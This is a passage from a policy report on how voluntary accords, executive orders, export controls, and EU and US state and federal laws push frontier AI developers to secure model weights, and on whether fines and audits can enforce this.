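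| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for these controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

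Fixed dates solve one problem with the developers' own conditional promises, because no company has to wait for a rival to go first. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to be audited against, and each company will write its own standards. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits and does not define who qualifies as an auditor.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters the same day that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

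A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of overstating how well it encrypted meetings. Zoom settled and accepted a compulsory security programme, but paid no fine. The FTC could try to bring a similar case against a signatory that announced an audit and then gave the auditor nothing to examine. It would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult with wording as loose as "robust internal controls". Signatories to the Accord promise nothing about weights, so a company whose weights were stolen would not have broken it.

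The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to agree on a minimum level of protection for model weights. But the White House's approval would not protect them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The signatories would therefore still have to avoid discussing release dates.

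### Government access before release

Four months before the Accord, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, describes how it should work. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. The next step is a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

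The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protect the developer's model during the review, for example from a government tester who might leak it or an agency with a weak network, but they don't require the developer to improve security in its own data centre, where the weights are otherwise kept.

The conditions are necessary because a review can give thieves another place to steal from. Even the NSA, which is among the best-defended organisations in the world, lost some of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Criminals and foreign states soon used the tools, most famously in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

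How much risk a review adds depends on what "access" means. If officials send questions to a model on the developer's servers, they never handle the weights, and the extra risk is small. But testers may not want to send questions about secret military systems to a private company. They would prefer a copy of the model on a classified network, which would be well protected but would still be a second copy that could be stolen. A developer could avoid the choice by building a secure site that holds the weights, where cleared officials could come to ask their questions. This would fit well with the SL5 draft's design, and the site would remain useful after the review.

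A president can ask for more than this by executive order. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to require developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights against physical and digital theft. The order didn't set a minimum level of protection, but it would have given officials information that they could otherwise only ask developers to volunteer. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule requiring regular reports.

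The framework that was supposed to follow from the June order may contain more than the order itself, but outsiders can't tell. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, because they could reveal what American spies know about other countries' systems, and developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen. The case for keeping security conditions secret is weaker, because RAND published its five security levels without making theft any easier, and developers can't prepare to meet conditions they haven't seen.

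### What it costs to decline

The order does not penalise developers that stay out, but Levi and colleagues expect them to face informal disadvantages. A developer that declines may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner for someone else's model.

Taking part delays a model's release. If a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's level, had a new model that would raise that revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $410 million in sales. That is much less than the billions that strong security would cost, and the developer can keep improving the model while it waits.

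The order would burden small developers more than large ones. Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider what staff and security clearances they would need for classified testing. A large developer can assign a team to this, but a start-up may have no cleared staff and no other product to sell during the delay. If the government's trusted partners are mostly large firms, a small developer may also wait longer than its competitors to use the best models for its own defence. The order limits the burden by covering only models with advanced cyber capabilities, which few small companies can afford to train.

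### The export rule of January 2025

Export controls let the government forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended them to model weights. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to almost any country, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse one. The main exception let companies based in the US or in 18 closely allied countries store the weights abroad if they met security conditions.

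That made it the first US rule to make protecting a frontier model's weights a condition of something a developer might want to do. But it did not cover the most important location, the US itself. A developer that kept all its weights there was not exporting them, so the rule did not require it to protect them, and thieves would ignore the need for an export licence.

Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-rate partners. Most of the controversy was about the rule's limits on chip exports. The decision also covered the conditions for storing weights, which the administration could have kept without the export limits.

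### Anthropic withdraws two models

A year later the same administration used export controls on models more drastically. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

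Anthropic had to withdraw its models ten days after the executive order was issued, when the agencies still had seven weeks to set up their testing process. Anthropic therefore could not have avoided the withdrawal by going through that process first.

The episode's effect on security depends on the terms of the models' return, since a licence can come with conditions. If the department required stronger protection of the weights, it would have achieved in 19 days what years of voluntary promises had not. If it only restricted who could use the models, the weights would be as easy to steal as before.

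The company faced much more pressure than the Pentagon can exert as a customer. If two models bring in half the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year, withdrawing them for 19 days costs about $1.3 billion in sales, more than six times the full value of a $200 million Pentagon contract. The actual loss could be smaller because some customers would use an older model for a few weeks, or it could be larger if customers moved to a competitor permanently.

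In the earlier worked example, raising security to the level best for society left the company $9.4 billion worse off. A withdrawal would cost it that much in sales after about four and a half months. Export controls are therefore probably the only one of the three instruments that could make a developer buy the expensive layers of security. A company that defied them would risk far more than lost sales, because civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, the department can bar the company from exporting, and individuals who break the law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

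The Commerce Department could use this power to improve security by letting a developer serve foreign customers only if it protected its weights at, say, SL4. It could also extend the condition to models that a developer never sells, which purchasing rules can't cover. Under US export law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country is exporting it. A developer with foreign researchers might therefore need a licence for them to work on its own in-house model. But so many of the industry's technical staff are foreign that a strict version could stop the research it was meant to protect. Officials would have to be able to identify developers with good security and grant them licences generously.

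The approach could also create a perverse incentive to publish model weights. Export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can download, and the January 2025 rule exempted published weights. A developer that found the security conditions too expensive could escape them by publishing its weights. Few companies would do this with their most valuable product, but the rules would apply only to developers that try to keep their weights secret.

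### Is this a licensing system?

The June order states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Both can be true, because the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under the order, not the powers the Commerce Department already has under export law.

Whether the voluntary review works like a licence depends on what developers expect to happen if they skip it. Let D be the cost of the delay, W the cost of a forced withdrawal, and p the increase in the chance of a withdrawal if the developer doesn't take part. A developer that cares only about money will volunteer if

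pW > D

With the figures above, D is $410 million and W is $1.3 billion, so the developer volunteers once p exceeds about 32%. If a withdrawal might last four and a half months, a p of just over 4% is enough. After June 2026, a developer could reasonably believe that the risk was that high. It would then submit its models for review and follow the reviewers' recommendations without a law requiring it to.

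There are reasons not to call this licensing. A developer can still lawfully release a model without permission, which would be an offence under a true licensing system. One forced withdrawal and one request for a limited release are also a small sample. The government may have seen a specific danger in those models that it would have acted on under any system, and it may leave most other models alone.

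But the informal version is in some ways worse for developers than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally state who needs a licence, what the applicant must show, how quickly officials must decide and how to appeal, whereas developers now have to guess. This is a particular problem for security, because the expensive measures take years to build. A company might spend billions on SL4 if it knew that doing so would keep its models on the market, but it has much less reason to if officials might withdraw them anyway or never ask about security.

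### Discretion and legal authority

Officials with this much discretion can use it for other purposes. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon when it had to withdraw its models. The Commerce Department may have had a good reason unrelated to the dispute, but Anthropic's competitors will wonder whether it did. If they conclude that staying on good terms with the administration protects them better than securing their model weights, they will invest in lobbying.

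Chip exports provide a precedent for using a restriction justified by national security at least partly to raise money. The department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without publishing a general rule, and it did this to Nvidia in 2022 and 2025 over chips for China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and critics questioned whether the deal was legal.

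It is also uncertain how well export law fits a model that customers use over the internet without receiving its weights. In guidance going back to 2009, the Commerce Department has generally treated the remote use of software as a service, not an export of the software. To restrict a hosted model, officials need another basis. They might argue that the model's answers contain controlled technical information, or that the service supports a foreign military or intelligence agency. Either argument could justify blocking particular users or subjects, but it is harder to see how it would justify keeping the model from ordinary American customers, unless the developer can't reliably separate them from other customers.

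A developer that took these questions to court would start at a disadvantage. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. Judges can still consider whether officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but they generally defer to the government on national security. A lawsuit would also take far longer than 19 days, and most companies would rather negotiate and get their product back.

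The closest historical case ended without a clear answer. In the 1990s the US required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system violated free speech, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. Bernstein wanted to publish source code that people could read. A company that sells answers from a secret model has a weaker free speech claim, but the panel's concern about officials' discretion applies to AI as well.

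### The case for voluntary rules

The administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this preference on the day of the Accord. The best argument for this approach is speed. The Accord took about a week from first idea to signatures, and nine weeks later the companies had agreed on deadlines. By contrast, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors took almost six years to appear in contracts, and the Pentagon then suspended the most important part of the scheme.

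Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. The January 2025 export rule relied on a fixed threshold of computing power, which can go out of date as developers get more capability out of less training, whereas six companies and a task force can revise a one-page text at their next meeting. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

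The speed of a voluntary agreement is less of an advantage when a company has to do something expensive. The Accord's signatories promised things that most of them could do cheaply, such as forming a team, hiring an auditor and holding a meeting. AI companies' own safety frameworks show how reluctant they are to make unconditional promises of anything as costly as strong protection for weights. A voluntary agreement could spread measures up to about SL3 quite quickly, but it would probably stop there. The Accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

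Voluntary cooperation can also produce more honest reports. Since 1976 American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. They have told NASA a great deal that they might have hidden from a regulator. A developer might show its weak points to officials who only wanted to help fix them. But the government that invites developers to show it their models has also forced one developer to withdraw two models, and a developer that reveals a weakness during a review may give officials a reason to hold back its model. To get honest reports about security, the administration would have to promise not to use them to hold back models, and developers would have to believe that promise.

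## What do the laws require, and do the penalties bite?

Officials who rely on informal pressure don't have to say how much security is enough. A law can specify this in advance and set a penalty for falling short, but few laws do so yet. The European Union requires "adequate" protection for the most capable models. California requires large developers to publish a security policy and follow it. The US Congress has not passed a security rule that covers frontier developers in general.

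### The EU requires adequate protection

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access, and the need to secure weights, algorithms, servers and data. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American ones. It probably doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market.

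The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail what "adequate" could mean. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on protecting models, and Meta refused to sign.

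Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. Foreign intelligence services must therefore be included only if the company expects them. A March 2025 draft made RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) the minimum. The final text doesn't specify a level, but the attackers it requires companies to include are roughly those of SL3.

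An appendix lists measures under five headings: general security, protection of unreleased weights, safer interfaces to the weights, insider threats, and checks that the defences work. A signatory should, for example, keep a register of every device that holds weights, encrypt the weights in storage, run background checks on staff with access to them, and hire outsiders to test its defences. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as its models become more capable. It need not meet the commitment for a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download.

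Some flexibility makes sense, since even RAND's experts disagreed about some controls, though it makes violations harder to prove. An inspector can easily see that a listed measure is missing, but showing that the company's substitute falls short of the objective could take months of technical argument.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to fix problems, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies for refusing to hand over documents or give access. The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine in the first four months, which is a short time for an EU investigation. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since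 27 July 2026, gave AI developers no extra time to meet their security duties. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but that category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

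SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for its own use, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state.

New York legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act requires a published framework and incident reports within 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January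 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, says the three state measures share common requirements. It also calls for yearly outside audits, an idea that probably comes from Illinois, since the other two measures don't require them.

### Following a policy or reaching a level

California and New York require developers to keep their promises but don't specify what they must promise. A company could write that it protects its weights with "controls appropriate to the risk", stay at SL2 and comply fully. A more precise and ambitious policy is easier to break. When Anthropic changed SL4 from a commitment to a recommendation in February 2026, it reduced what California could hold it to, whatever its reasons. SB 53 requires a developer that makes such a change to publish a justification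 within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission.

A law that requires developers to follow their own policies still has some value. In the two-firm game, a promise to adopt strong security helps only if the rival believes it, and promises are more believable when the state punishes firms for breaking them. Such a law also takes little time to write, because legislators don't have to settle technical questions on which specialists disagree.

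A duty to reach a set level of security would do more, because it would bind every company equally. American nuclear plants have such a duty. Their regulator defines the size, weapons and skills of the attacking force that a plant must repel, and stages mock attacks at least every three years. RAND's security levels would suit the same approach. But even the nuclear rules don't require a plant to withstand an attack by an enemy state. A regulator who demanded SL4 or SL5 today would also be taking a side among experts who disagree about the fundamentals.

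The EU's duty falls between the two. The Commission can reject a policy that is too weak, which California can't do, but a developer can't know beforehand how strong a policy the Commission will require.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in the House of Representatives on 23 July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. The sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

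The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, earned more than $50 million over three years, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The bill would require every large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for non-public weights, which resembles SB 53. But it would also give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. Those regulations could make developers responsible for reaching a set level of security, for example by requiring every framework to aim for SL3, or they could only require every framework to have a chapter on weights. The bill's text allows either, so its effect on security would depend mostly on who became under secretary.

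Under the bill, an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. For very large developers, a second organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would also judge whether the framework was good enough. If this organisation recommended better security, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill sets penalties for failing to answer or for lying, but it doesn't expressly penalise a developer that answers honestly and then does nothing.

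The definition of "good enough" also limits what the assessors could demand. They would compare a model's benefits with the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That would include a theft that helped criminals build a biological weapon, but probably not one that only helped another country catch up in AI research, which many supporters of stronger security worry about most.

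The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are much stricter than SB 53's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

| Law | Developers it covers | Security duty | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, by default above 10²⁵ calculations | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
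| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a policy on securing unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Above 10²⁶ calculations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a policy that meets federal minimum requirements | US attorney general and participating states | $1 million per violation per day |

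OpenAI's blueprint, which appeared seven weeks before the bill, says that companies should "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections" for unreleased weights. This is more direct than the bill, which would require companies to describe their protections and then follow the description. But the blueprint doesn't specify a level of security, and it calls for "enforceable consequences" without suggesting penalty amounts.

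Khan (2026) criticizes that vagueness in a paper also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan argues that audits and disclosure can detect a failure but don't bind anyone unless the law specifies what happens next. The audits OpenAI proposes would also test a company only against its own framework. Khan notes that Anthropic made a stricter proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

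### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these laws use the size of a training run to decide whom they cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that coverage should depend on the company instead. Its sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing general AI models. Ball later joined the White House as an adviser.

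They argue in part that the number of calculations used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly stayed below the usual threshold. Much of its ability came from doing more computation before it answered, which a training threshold doesn't cover. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing power used to produce artificial training data. A threshold based on a model's dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

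For security, the stronger part of their argument is that some risks don't come from any particular model. A developer may fail to guard a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems. Rules about models would miss both problems. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mostly miss them, since their security clauses refer only to model weights.

The choice of threshold also matters for companies that sell little. Suppose a developer spent $3 billion a year on research, kept its best model in-house and had almost no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it, but SB 53's main duties and the FRONTIER Act's security rules would not, because they apply only above a minimum revenue.

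Companies could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to recognize such arrangements as evasion, and that with so few frontier companies it would be obvious. They have no good answer for a future in which small firms can build dangerous models cheaply. They also take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their proposal would improve how a security law selects companies without making its requirements stricter.

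### Where federal preemption stands

Congress can preempt state laws, which means replacing them or forbidding states to enforce them. Supporters of preemption say that developers can't reasonably follow dozens of rulebooks. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language that November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

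The privacy group EPIC has fought each of these federal moves, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state laws stand for now, and EPIC's argument is largely right because an agency can override state law only where Congress has given it that power.

An early draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date and covers three subjects: disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. A requirement to reach SL4 falls under none of these. On a literal reading, then, the bill would displace the states' mild disclosure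 rules but leave states free to impose much harsher security requirements, which is surely not what its sponsors intend.

Khan warns that Congress might preempt state laws before a federal system is working. The bill would do this, because its preemption clause has no delayed start date, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. During that time, a large developer might have no enforceable duty in the US to follow a policy on protecting its model weights. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

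The bill's prospects are poor in the current Congress. After the Hugging Face break-in, one Democrat was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

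Bills that haven't passed lapse in January, when a new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can still veto what they pass. The FRONTIER Act already had supporters in both parties, so a similar bill seems more likely to become law than a strict one backed by only one party. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

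### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a security rule costs a developer $500 million a year more than it would choose to spend, a figure invented for illustration. By the earlier penalty formula, the fine F multiplied by q, the chance that a regulator discovers the violation, proves it and collects the money, must then exceed $500 million. The table applies this cost to a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

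| Penalty | Most it could cost in a year | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasts all year | $365 million | Cannot deter |
| FRONTIER Act, two violations that last all year | $730 million | Above 68% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | Above 33% |

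A $1 million fine would not change this company's decision even if it were certain to be caught. California would have to prove more than 500 separate violations a year for the fines to exceed what the company saves. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines come much closer, but the fines for a single violation always total less than the savings. If the company hides the violation for three years, it saves $1.5 billion and owes at most $1.1 billion.

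The EU's fine can deter, but the required one-in-three chance of being fined is harder to reach than it seems. If the Commission had a 60% chance of discovering weak security and then a 50% chance of proving it inadequate, q would be only 30%. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of revenue, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue the previous year. At that rate the company in the example would pay $550 million, and q would have to exceed 91% for the fine to deter it.

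A penalty set as a percentage of revenue is also a weak deterrent for smaller companies, whose models might be just as dangerous if stolen. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty is $300 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

None of these fines is large enough to make the most expensive protection worth buying. Even if detection were certain, a fine would have to be about 19% of the company's revenue to outweigh the $9.4 billion loss in the earlier worked example.

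A small fine may still be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to meet. Writing a security policy costs far less than $500 million, so the threat of a $1 million fine may well persuade a company to publish one. Many companies also obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would be cheaper. But a developer under pressure from faster rivals has a strong reason to make that calculation, and California's law lets it cut the cost of complying by promising less.

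### Orders, personal liability and reputation

An order to stop selling a model can hurt a developer much more than a fine. If a developer earned a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in the EU, a ban on selling there would cost it about $27 million a day, and after 55 days the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. The Commission might hesitate to impose a ban because European businesses would lose a tool they rely on and Washington could retaliate. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case. The threat of a ban is more believable for a new model that nobody depends on yet.

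Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could tie the order to security measures, for example by letting a company continue only on an isolated network. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, which would deter the company in the example if the chance of punishment were 14%. But weak security alone would rarely count as an imminent catastrophic risk. It might count if a developer discovered an intruder near the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon.

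The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they may have done when they made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Developers would get written reasons, a hearing and a way to challenge an order in court. The government would lose the tool that has put the most pressure on a developer so far, unless it could give a different reason for using it.

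States and regulators are also trying older laws. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, in an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company's first settlement with the commission often involves no fine, but breaking the settlement can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. That was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, three times the share that the AI Act allows.

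Personal liability works differently, because a manager can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could go to prison for up to ten years. The risk is that the law punishes the wrong person, since security chiefs often don't control the budget. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a breach. Cases like his may discourage deception, but they may also discourage good people from taking the job. Under US accounting law, chief executives of listed companies must sign their company's accounts, and can go to prison if they know that what they sign is false. If chief executives of AI developers had to sign a similar statement about who can access the model weights, the liability would fall on someone with the power to pay for better protection.

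A developer's reputation for security depends on what outsiders can learn about it. An EU fine for poor security would make the news and might worry business customers, even if the amount were small. Under SB 53, the public can read a developer's policy but gets no independent finding on whether the developer follows it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a summary of each audit, although they could redact details that might help an attacker. A developer with weak security would then have to explain a bad audit to customers and investors before any theft had happened.

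## Who checks, and can the checkers be trusted?

An unfavorable audit can embarrass a developer only if the auditor finds the weakness and is free to report it. Fines and contract terms also depend on someone finding and reporting the weakness. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well a developer guards its models.

Developers have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. A full account of a company's network, staff vetting and unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker much more than it would help the public. Outsiders therefore see only a general policy and have to trust the developer about the rest.

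A record without known thefts is weak evidence of good security. If thieves had a 45% chance of stealing a developer's weights in any given year, the developer would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going five years without a theft. The developer also might not notice a theft, and its record would then look clean even though its weights had been stolen.

Even a thorough inspection soon goes out of date, because developers keep adding models, tools, suppliers and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

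### Checking, attacking and judging

An assessor can check whether a security measure exists by reading policies, inspecting settings and interviewing staff. If a developer claims that two people must approve every access to its weights, for example, the assessor can pick 50 recent instances of access and look for both approvals. Such checks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they rarely reveal gaps that no rule covers.

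A penetration test can reveal such gaps. The company hires experts to try to break in, and they look for small weaknesses they can combine. If they succeed, the defences were inadequate. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a real intelligence agency might succeed where the hired experts failed.

The more skilled the testers, the more reassuring it is when they fail to break in. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's defences are adequate to keep out a certain state agency. If testers who would get through inadequate defences 60% of the time fail, the chance that the defences are adequate rises to 71%. If the testers would get through only 20% of the time, it rises to just 56%. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap test by mediocre hackers is weak evidence of protection against spies.

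The hardest part is judging whether the defences are good enough against a particular attacker. Anthropic's 2025 security policy listed the attackers it covered, including criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. Stelling and colleagues, who quote the policy, gave it only 10% on whether it set measurable thresholds for containment. An assessor would know which attackers Anthropic meant to stop, but not how often an attack could succeed before the company broke its promise.

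British banks have a good method for testing their security. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, specialists study which attackers are likely to target a bank and how those attackers work. Testers then imitate them on the bank's live systems. AI has no equivalent yet. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier simulated attacks as the second most cost-effective of all their priorities for AI security.

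### What the usual certificates prove

Companies often answer questions about security by pointing to a certificate. The three most common ones mainly cover the easiest of these jobs.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Does the assessor simulate an attack? | Does it show that defences would stop a named attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the controls that a company describes exist and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months | No, though the assessor may check that the company commissioned a test | No |
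| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security risks | No, with the same exception | No, because the company decides which risks to accept |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing its use and development of AI | No | No |

The company also chooses much of what the audit covers. A developer could get a SOC 2 report on the service it sells to customers and leave out the research cluster where it keeps its best weights.

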